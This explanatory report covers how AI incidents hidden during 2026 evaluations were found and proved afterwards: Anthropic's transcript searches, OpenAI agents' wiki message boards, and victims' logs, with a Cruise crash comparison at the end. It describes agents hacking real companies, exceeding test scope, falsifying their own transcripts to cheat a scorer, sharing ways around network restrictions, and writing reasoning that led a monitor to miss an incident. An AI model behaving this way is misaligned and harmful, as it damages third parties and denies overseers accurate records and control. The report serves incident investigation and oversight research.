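# How hidden AI incidents are found and proved after the fact

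## What a hidden AI incident is

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of one of its Claude models had broken into an outside party's computer system during a test in January. Nobody noticed at the time. In July the company searched its stored records for this kind of event and missed it. Anthropic staff found the break-in in August while assembling files for an outside investigator.

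An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. An incident is hidden if nobody noticed it, if the people who knew about it did not report it, or if someone (possibly the AI system itself) altered or erased the evidence. Investigators must then establish what happened from whatever evidence remains, such as the developer's files, traces on other people's machines, or the model's behavior when researchers run it again.

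Most of the incidents that became known in the summer of 2026 involved agents, AI models that act over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Many of the incidents happened during an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers usually run evaluations in a closed-off environment so that the model's actions don't affect anyone outside it.

Tests of hacking ability depend most on that enclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common format in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information, the "flag". Developers leave off some of the safeguards that released models have, to measure what the underlying model can do. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests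 models, describes tests that went further, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. An agent instructed to attack something can do real damage if the enclosure has a gap. The damage may also go unnoticed for a long time, because the people running the test expect its records to be full of hacking.

### Unnoticed, unreported, altered

Nobody noticed the January break-in. In cases like it, the evidence tends to be in good shape because nobody had a reason to touch it. The developer still has its records from the evaluation, and the victim's machines may still hold traces of the break-in, but nobody has examined them. Victims can't be relied on to detect these attacks. When Anthropic contacted the organizations that its models had attacked in three other cases, the two it managed to reach had detected nothing. The main threat to this kind of evidence is time, because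 computers routinely overwrite old records and a victim who does not know about a break-in has no reason to save them.

An unreported incident leaves the same records, plus whatever the people who knew about it wrote to one another, but the party that kept quiet holds all of them. Outsiders have to rely on traces on machines the company does not control and on insiders who are willing to talk. They had both in the case of a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board since May 2026. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that researchers found the agents' edits on the public site, and that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki activity would not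 have belonged in a report on the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because the two were unrelated. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed the wiki episode only after the Reuters story.

Altered traces are harder to deal with because the record an investigator would normally trust is in doubt. The investigator may be able to compare it with a second record of the same moment, kept somewhere the agent could not reach, or find contradictions within the altered record. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents worked out how to make their stored records show one command while the machine ran another. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to study the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)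 reports at least 96 records with falsified entries, out of roughly 1,300. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious trials. It saw no agent succeed in rewriting or deleting the stored records after the fact, but could not rule out that one had.

A single case can be hidden in more than one way. The wiki activity began in May, and if OpenAI officials learned of it only in the summer, the company failed to notice it for months and then failed to report it for weeks. Both failures look the same to an outsider, who sees only a late disclosure. Telling them apart requires knowing when the event happened, when the company found out and when it told anyone. For Anthropic's break-in, these dates are January, August and September. In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, in some of which models had concealed their mistakes. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six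 new AI safety incidents*, date the earliest to the previous October but do not say when OpenAI discovered it, so it is unclear whether the company was slow to notice the incident or to report it.

The disclosures came close together. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*), and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Anthropic followed on July 30, Meta on August 5, and AISI in August. OpenAI and METR published reports on the Hugging Face attack on August 26. Reuters reported the wiki case on September 4, and Infosecurity Magazine dates Anthropic's post about the January break-in to September 9. OpenAI's six incidents became public on September 16. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists further disclosures by Google on September 18, the Australian government (about an OpenAI agent) on September 24,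 and OpenAI on September 25.

### What the records contain

A log is a computer system's record of events, such as a web server's list of visits or a network's list of connections. The most important log in these cases is the transcript, the stored record of one agent run. AISI describes it as containing the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs.

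An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A company asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes (GB) on a full server, and the instruction permits it to delete files only in the folder for temporary files. The transcript opens with that instruction and continues:

| Step | Reasoning written before acting | Action | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to see what is taking up the space. | List the size of every folder | Temporary files 2 GB, backups 90 GB |
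| 2 | Temporary files won't be enough. The backups may be old. | List the backup folder | 30 files, the newest from last night |
| 3 | These look like leftovers. Removing them solves the problem. | Delete everything in the backup folder | Done, 90 GB freed |
| 4 | The task is complete. | Send a final report: "Freed the space by clearing temporary files" | Run ends |

The second column is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Real transcripts have the same structure but are far longer. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one went past 2,000 actions. A record that long may contain only one line like step 3.

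### Did it happen, what happened, and why

Investigators have three separate things to establish, and the same evidence does not serve equally well for all of them.

In the example, step 3 is enough to establish that something happened, because it shows the agent deleting files it had no permission to delete. Someone who saw only the final report would find nothing wrong. It is much harder to establish that nothing happened, since that requires looking everywhere such a step might be recorded, and Anthropic's July search shows how a whole set of transcripts can be missed.

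The transcript is a start in establishing exactly what happened, but an investigator would also want to know which files were in the folder, whether copies existed elsewhere and whether anyone needed them. The server's own deletion log can confirm when the deletion happened and how extensive it was. It can also expose a falsified transcript. If the agent had made step 3 display a harmless command, the transcript would not match the server's log, provided the agent could not reach that log as well.

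In its chain of thought, the model called the backups leftovers immediately after a result showed that one of them was from the previous night. This evidence is consistent with several explanations of why the incident happened.

If the listing had shown nothing newer than ten years old, this would naturally be called an accident, meaning harm that neither a person nor the AI system was aiming at. Because the listing showed a file from last night, recklessness fits better, meaning that the agent carried on despite signs that it might do harm. The two overlap, since nobody aims at the harm in a reckless act either, but recklessness adds that the warning signs were there. It could also be sabotage, which is deliberate damage or deception by a person or by the AI system. The agent may have wanted the backups gone and used "leftovers" as a pretext, or somebody may have tampered with its instructions.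 The command and the empty folder would be the same in all three cases. The false report in step 4 doesn't settle the matter either, because it could be a careless summary or a cover-up.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users want. The term concerns what the model would do on other occasions as well as what it did on this one, so a single deleted folder is weak evidence of misalignment.

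The real cases support the view that "why" is usually the least certain of the three. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, and it attributed the incidents more to mistakes in how the tests were set up and run than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind and thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward conclusions that let them carry on. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic's account of the break-ins changed far less. The September post got two details wrong, how long a malicious software package had stayed online and how many systems one model had entered, and Anthropic corrected both the next day. Mistakes like these can be corrected by checking the records more closely. There is no such simple check for a model's beliefs, and Anthropic's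 own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold one.

Explaining why an agent acted as it did is difficult partly because "why" covers both what the agent wanted at the time and how its training produced a model that would pursue it in this way. METR could give a fairly definite account of the agents' aims in the Hugging Face attack by reading their chains of thought. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. METR's agreed scope with OpenAI did not include how training led to this behavior. Anthropic did look into the training of its own models and found no single root cause.

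### How this differs from an air crash or an ordinary break-in

After an air crash, investigators have the wreckage, the flight recorders and perhaps the radio traffic. They can put a new crew in a simulator, but they cannot send the original crew, with the same memories, into the same storm again. Investigators of an ordinary computer break-in have logs, and they must infer what the intruder was thinking unless someone catches and questions the intruder.

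An AI incident may come with reasoning that the model wrote at each step as it acted, which is more than either of those investigations normally has. The reasoning is an incomplete record of what went on inside the model. Anthropic, which relied on it more than on any other method, notes that models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions.

Investigators can also rerun a copy of the model from some point in the stored transcript, changing the text it sees to find out whether it acts differently. This is usually called resampling. In the backup example, they could restart the agent just before step 3 and change the listing so that the newest file is ten years old, or add a line stating that these are the only copies. If the agent deletes the folder just as often whatever the listing shows, the age of the files probably had little to do with its decision, despite what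 it wrote about leftovers.

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a thorough independent investigation requires investigators to run every model involved, have complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. In the Hugging Face case, METR read transcripts and talked to researchers but could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

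The remaining difference makes the investigator's job harder, because an agent may be able to alter the record of its own actions, whereas an aircraft cannot edit its flight recorder. Human intruders also delete logs, a familiar problem in computer security, but an agent may be working inside the system that produces the record, and it may have reasons to tamper other than avoiding blame. In the cases METR saw, the agents that planned to tamper with their transcripts wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would read them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the falsified entries still ended up in the evidence.

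## Searching a company's own stored records

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The incident prompted Anthropic to start checking, two days later, whether its own models had ever reached the internet from hacking tests that should have had no access to it. By the next day, Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests and found three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

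The review was fast partly because the company used an AI agent to do the searching. Anthropic later realized that the agent had missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the transcript of the January break-in. Staff found the break-in only when they assembled files for METR. In July the company had dated its earliest incidents to April, about three months too late, and *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, repeated that date. Reading the chosen files more carefully would not have corrected the error, because the relevant transcripts were not among them.

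### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but the network settings left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until the July review. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

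In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by giving the target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of a separate configuration mistake in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target and found a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

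Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, it failed to get the name from the fictional company, then discovered a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model switched targets after about 1,800 actions. It downloaded the real company's user records and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

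Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its test environment with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so the model registered an account there and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, and the run timed out while the model was preparing another.

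The fourth model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, lost its target partway through because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. Looking for a replacement, it scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. After more than 1,200 actions, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

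Nobody stepped in in any of these cases. The runs ended because a budget ran out, a server died, a time limit passed or a model ended the run itself, all of which are normal ways for a test to end. Anyone who looked only at the results would presumably have seen a few failed attempts to find the flag.

The Opus 4.7 transcript also contains possible evidence of other incidents. Inside the real company's system, the model found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects other AI agents left them there. They could have come from Anthropic's other runs or from another developer's tests, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that models from several of Irregular's customers targeted a real site in the same way.

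### Finding an attack among attacks

Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days. By its count, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help in finding them because it flags most of what the models are supposed to do.

Incidents are also rare, which makes them harder to find. Suppose a monitor caught all six bad runs in Anthropic's July review and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones. Somebody would then have to find the six among about 1,400 false alarms. Whether a run is an incident depends only on who owns the machine under attack, and a hacking command looks the same whoever owns it.

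The UK's AISI avoided this problem by monitoring data transfers rather than the agents' commands. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI began a hacking test on July 25 with internet access deliberately switched on. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days later, whereas the January break-in at Anthropic took seven months to come to light. AISI contained the activity within about an hour and then identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Measuring the data leaving a network doesn't show what an agent was doing, but it also doesn't produce false alarms merely because the agent is hacking. It would probably miss a break-in that moved little data.

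### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched again, this time through roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all of the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which probes models for dangerous abilities), along with transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, practice tasks from training, and subagents (helper agents that other agents start).

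A first scan checked all 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Most of these were presumably harmless, since web addresses are common in ordinary code and documentation. Claude then reviewed the flagged records, which would have taken one person almost 400 working years at five minutes each. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

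Such a search cannot find an incident whose transcript is not in the collection. The July search missed the January case for this reason. The new collection was more than 3,000 times larger, which makes a repeat less likely, but it covered "many" of the evaluations unrelated to hacking, so some were left out.

The address scan misses harm that leaves no internet address in the text. It would miss the agent in the invented example that deleted a company's backups, because that agent never went online. It might also miss an agent that reached the internet through another machine and recorded only that machine's internal address. Two of Anthropic's models did reach the internet through another machine. Their transcripts contained enough other signs for the scan to flag them, but the transcript of a shorter run might not.

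Claude's review can fail if it relies on what the model wrote about its own actions. Anthropic saw this happen with a different monitoring system, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in stored transcripts. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and they concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified its actions as harming nobody. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

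Removing the chain of thought from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the reasoning hid one incident but helped reveal another. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in, but Anthropic thinks the monitor probably would have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would be one way to catch both kinds of incident, but it would double the cost.

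The reviewer in the large search recognized the Mythos 5 incident, but the researchers already knew about that case when they designed the search and would almost certainly have rejected a design that missed it.

### How much could the search have missed?

Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that a search works well, because four cases are so few. If the search has the same chance of catching each incident, and catching one does not affect its chance of catching another, then its chance of finding all four is the catch rate raised to the fourth power. A search that catches 90% of incidents would find all four 66% of the time, and one that catches only 47% would still do so about 5% of the time. Statisticians often reject an explanation if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, finding all four rules out only catch rates below about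 47%.

The search also found no new incidents, which is evidence that the records contain few, if any, others. If they had contained three more of the same kind, a good search would almost certainly have found at least one.

| Share of incidents the search catches | Chance of finding all four known incidents | Chance of missing all of three unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
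| 47% | 5% | 15% |
| 30% | 1% | 34% |

If there were five unknown incidents, the chance of missing all of them would be only about 4%, even at a catch rate of 47%. So if the assumptions hold, the records probably don't contain many more break-ins like these four, though one or two more are quite possible.

The assumptions are doubtful, however, because the four are not a random sample of incidents. An earlier, cruder search had found three of them within a day, which suggests they were fairly easy to find. All four came from one contractor's hacking tests with the same kind of network mistake, and all involved long runs full of internet addresses, which is what the first scan looked for. A search could catch nearly all incidents of this kind but almost none in which an agent quietly damaged something inside the company. Testing the search on the four known cases cannot reveal that, because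 hard-to-find incidents are less likely to be known.

A company could better estimate its search's catch rate by planting invented incidents of many kinds among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. To rule out a catch rate below 90% by the same 5% standard, the search would have to find 29 planted cases out of 29. However, this tests the search only on the kinds of incident that the designers of the planted cases thought of.

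An outside organization can also check a company's records. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents. METR also has access to Anthropic staff, who may share confidential information with it.

### How the other companies found out

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. Irregular went through its logs and found that other customers' models had done similar things. On July 29 it notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a weakness in a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for running the site. On August 3 AISI told OpenAI that two of AISI's 19 events involved an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it learned of the website exploit and the two AISI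 events from its testers.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter asking for complete transcripts of the runs and the methods Meta had used to determine what the model was trying to do. In mid-August, SiliconANGLE reported that Meta was still investigating.

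Google's case took the longest to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only on September 18, the day the Wall Street Journal reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not considered public disclosure necessary.

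Irregular says these announcements concern the same underlying issue, which arose from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its incidents arose in different scenarios. The number of incidents depends on whether faulty tests, runs or victims are counted. Victims are difficult to count because the companies have mostly not named them, and models from different developers may have attacked the same victim.

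The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's review, which prompted Irregular's. Irregular then informed OpenAI, Meta and Google. Break-ins dating back to January surfaced within a few weeks of each other because people had started looking for them. The cluster in the summer of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that such incidents had become more common.

METR (2026) also checked its own tests and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update. It did not say how many runs it scanned or what method it used, so the result is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

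The largest count so far comes from unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, a September 26 report for Axios. They said OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes had surfaced in the companies' routine model assessments and investigations of model behavior. They included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites, message boards set up by agents and attempts to get around monitoring. The sources thought the total could grow much larger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had been slower than he would have liked, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

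The count of tens of thousands of episodes doesn't contradict Anthropic's count of four incidents, because the two include different things. The larger count covers two companies and includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behavior. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. In one set of tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its environment in 1.5% of runs, but the researchers had made the task impossible to solve any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 escape attempts and no outside victims. Anthropic's count leaves out anything less severe than the kind of break-in the company already knew about.

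### Records that were never kept, deleted or held elsewhere

Even a perfect search can find only what someone recorded. An agent's transcript leaves out anything the agent didn't observe. When the Mythos 5 package ran on 15 outside machines, the transcript could show only what the package sent back. Finding out what else it did there requires the machine owners' records.

Gaps in record-keeping can hide a large incident, as METR found in 2026. That March, an outside attacker got one of its agents to reveal an access key for AI models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR says its staff did not notice sooner because they were used to heavy usage and odd error messages from their own experiments. It also says that not every user could see on the internal dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding its limits, and that the credits were free, so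 no bill arrived. A runaway agent using the same key could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons. METR has since extended its logging.

Routine deletion can erase the evidence of an incident even when no one intends to hide it. In August, Anthropic could still find the January break-in because it had kept the transcript. If it had routinely deleted test records after six months, the same search would have found three incidents, and the company would have had no way of knowing about the fourth.

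The categories Anthropic names for its large search come from its own testing and training, so the result is little evidence of what Claude has done for customers. Some customers use models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store inputs or outputs. If an agent causes harm under this arrangement, the developer has no records to search, and any transcript is with the customer.

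When outside testers run the tests, they may hold records that the developer can't access. OpenAI based its account of the Irregular case on Irregular's investigation, including the statement that Irregular had found no impact beyond the affected site's own data. A contractor in this position is investigating its own mistake. It also has a legitimate reason not to hand over all its logs, because they include records of other customers' unreleased models. Irregular wants developers and testers to agree on rules for sharing transcripts before an incident happens.

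## Evidence held outside the company: public websites, victims and crashed cars

The people who run DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki, had no warning that OpenAI's agents would use it as a message board, whereas a contractor such as Irregular knows that AI models are running on its machines. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before the agents arrived in May 2026, and they made roughly 17,000 over the following weeks. Anyone could have read those edits, because a wiki keeps a public history of its changes.

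Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and fellow researchers Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen eventually found the posts in late August. They published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and its data on September 4.

### Finding and rebuilding the posts

The team had been looking for stray agents since the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the appendix that describes their search. They started by asking how an agent that is allowed to read the web but not write to it could still leave a message.

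A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits new content with a POST request. A developer who blocks everything except GET expects an agent to be able to read pages but not change them. Some very old software accepts edits inside GET requests, so opening a specially written address changes the page. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software might have this weakness, and then asked for examples of each kind. DseWiki runs on a descendant of UseModWiki, the second wiki program on the model's list.

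This search method was clever, but it finds only agents that used this trick on a public site, so it would miss any that left messages in private accounts.

According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the posts show that the agents had to answer timed questions about US statistics, with a few seconds for each, in sessions lasting less than an hour. Nothing in the task mentioned other agents. The agents used the wiki to pass answers to others that would reach the same questions later. One warned the others to post their results before giving a final answer, because the session would end immediately after it. Some tried to work out how the questions were selected so that they could predict the next ones. Agents also shared ways around their network restrictions, and one reported that a method had worked 14 minutes after another agent posted it.

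A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and started deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from June 16. On June 19, one agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, except for a short burst in early July.

The moderator deleted the pages because they looked like spam and there was no reason to preserve them. The researchers could still rebuild many of them from the wiki's edit history, but not all, because DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a total of roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including about 1,000 posts on other sites.

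### Tying the posts to OpenAI

The edit history showed that agents had written the messages. Working out whose agents they were took more inference, and the researchers had three main clues.

About half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, and a language model can be wrong about which company built it. Also, 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too.

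The third clue is the best one. SiliconANGLE reports that the wiki's visitor records for June 21 show human-like browsing from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco. The edits stopped the next day. The visit alone shows only that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki. But the agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, so it would be quite a coincidence if they stopped just after OpenAI staff first looked at it. The test may have been due to end then anyway.

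The published accounts differ on the date of the visits. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts them on June 21 and 22, but noze lists visits from 33 OpenAI addresses on June 26, four days after the edits stopped. Both could be right if a few employees looked first and others followed. If nobody from OpenAI visited before June 26, the visits would still show that people there knew about the wiki in June, but they would not help explain why the agents stopped.

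Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the link to OpenAI as an educated guess by the researchers, which remained unproven until the company confirmed it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) dates OpenAI's public acknowledgment to September 5, the day after the report came out.

The researchers still could not say whether the task was part of training or testing. They had no access to the agents' chains of thought, which they believed would have revealed far more about motives and strategy. In the Hugging Face case, METR could read the agents' reasoning, but by Mowshowitz's account the period it reviewed began on June 26. The main wiki activity had ended four days earlier.

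### When OpenAI knew

If the visits began on June 21, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki four weeks after the agents' first successful edit there, and the company said nothing publicly for another eleven weeks. Seetharaman and Satter's two sources said that officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. The server records and the sources could both be right if an engineer stopped the agents in June but senior staff didn't hear about it until August. OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked what it had known. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company also did not reply when asked whether it had known before Reuters contacted it.

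OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in research publications, and it regarded the wiki posts as another example of behavior it had already documented. The Hugging Face break-in, it said, was a security incident and went through the usual process for those. This explains why OpenAI issued no security notice about the wiki posts, but not why the moderator, who was deleting them by hand, heard nothing.

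Four insiders told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. In summarizing the Reuters story, Nolan wrote that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet, which is not in the Reuters text. Readers have no way to check anonymous employees' accounts of a meeting, whereas they can check claims about the wiki against its edit history.

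Willison found the idea of a cover-up baffling because the evidence was on dozens of public websites, though it had been there for two months before anyone outside OpenAI recognized it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. That date could help establish when the company knew about the incident.

### Following the traces to other sites

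Publishing the data let other people continue the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours. A volunteer group he belongs to has since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

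In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six individuals and groups. Many had matched text on the German wiki with identical text posted elsewhere around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators Reuters spoke to said there were more than ten, but Reuters could not verify every site.

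These matches are weaker evidence than the original find. Each connects a new site to the German wiki, and to OpenAI only through the wiki. Most consist of a handful of posts, and Axios reports that volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company. Some could also be hoaxes, because anyone could have copied the agents' names and phrases after September 4. A hoax is much less likely when a site's own history dates a post to May or June, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew what to imitate then.

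The sites' owners could have helped confirm the matches, but several did not answer reporters. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI said in early September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected less significantly.

### What victims notice

DseWiki's moderator saw the agents' posts within ten days of the first one and took them for spam. PyPI's security systems removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic later had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident and send them the technical details for recognizing it. In both cases the victim detected the harm without learning that an AI agent under test had caused it.

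Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and services that required no password, which helps explain why the first two organizations Anthropic contacted had detected nothing. Someone who logs in with a correct password looks much like an ordinary user. The break-in at an Australian government website was similar. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) dates it to June, three months before the prime minister made it public. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) links to the same small site's earlier report that Australia found out from an email.

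Victims can do much better once they know what to look for. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records after the other cases became known and published the results on October 5. It found unapproved edits and released a list of them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of these edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to do the same with a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Other agents wrote notes there about their tasks but did not appear to use them to coordinate.

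Wikimedia stated its findings cautiously, saying that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. A server's records can show how many requests arrived and from which addresses, but they can't always show whether the server would have coped without the agents' requests. Wikimedia also focused its search on OpenAI's agents, so it may have missed agents from other companies.

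Hugging Face noticed a break-in without being told and announced it three days before OpenAI discovered the attack, according to Willison's dates. It also published a technical timeline. A victim's timeline can show when intruders arrived and what they did on the victim's machines. This is especially useful when the agents have falsified some of their own transcripts, because investigators can compare the two records. An intruder with enough access can also alter the victim's logs, so agreement between the logs and the transcripts is better evidence than either one alone. The public did not learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI said so on July 21. The records of how the agents had planned the attack, and of their wish to cheat the test's scoring, were in OpenAI's transcripts and not on Hugging Face's machines.

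### The Cruise crash

Regulators dealt with withheld records from automated cars before anyone was investigating AI agents. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

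The crash was never hidden, but Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging. The best record of the dragging was video from the taxi's cameras, which Cruise controlled. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers, who had interviewed employees and read the company's emails and chat messages, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with regulators and city officials on October 3.

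According to the report, Cruise's representatives intended to play the full video in those meetings and rely on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in some of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had heard about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

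The written reports were easier to judge than the meetings, because investigators could compare them with the video. Cruise had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, and its first reports left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. That November, in a separate agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms.

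The two inquiries reached similar conclusions about what happened but differed more on why. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to mislead anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to an offense that is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. Neither document is fully independent evidence about intent, since Cruise paid for the first and negotiated the second. The evidence about who knew of the dragging, and when, is much stronger because it comes from messages employees wrote at the time.

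### The Tesla crash data

Cruise had the video but failed to describe it properly. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit in federal court in Miami, Tesla said it could not find the record.

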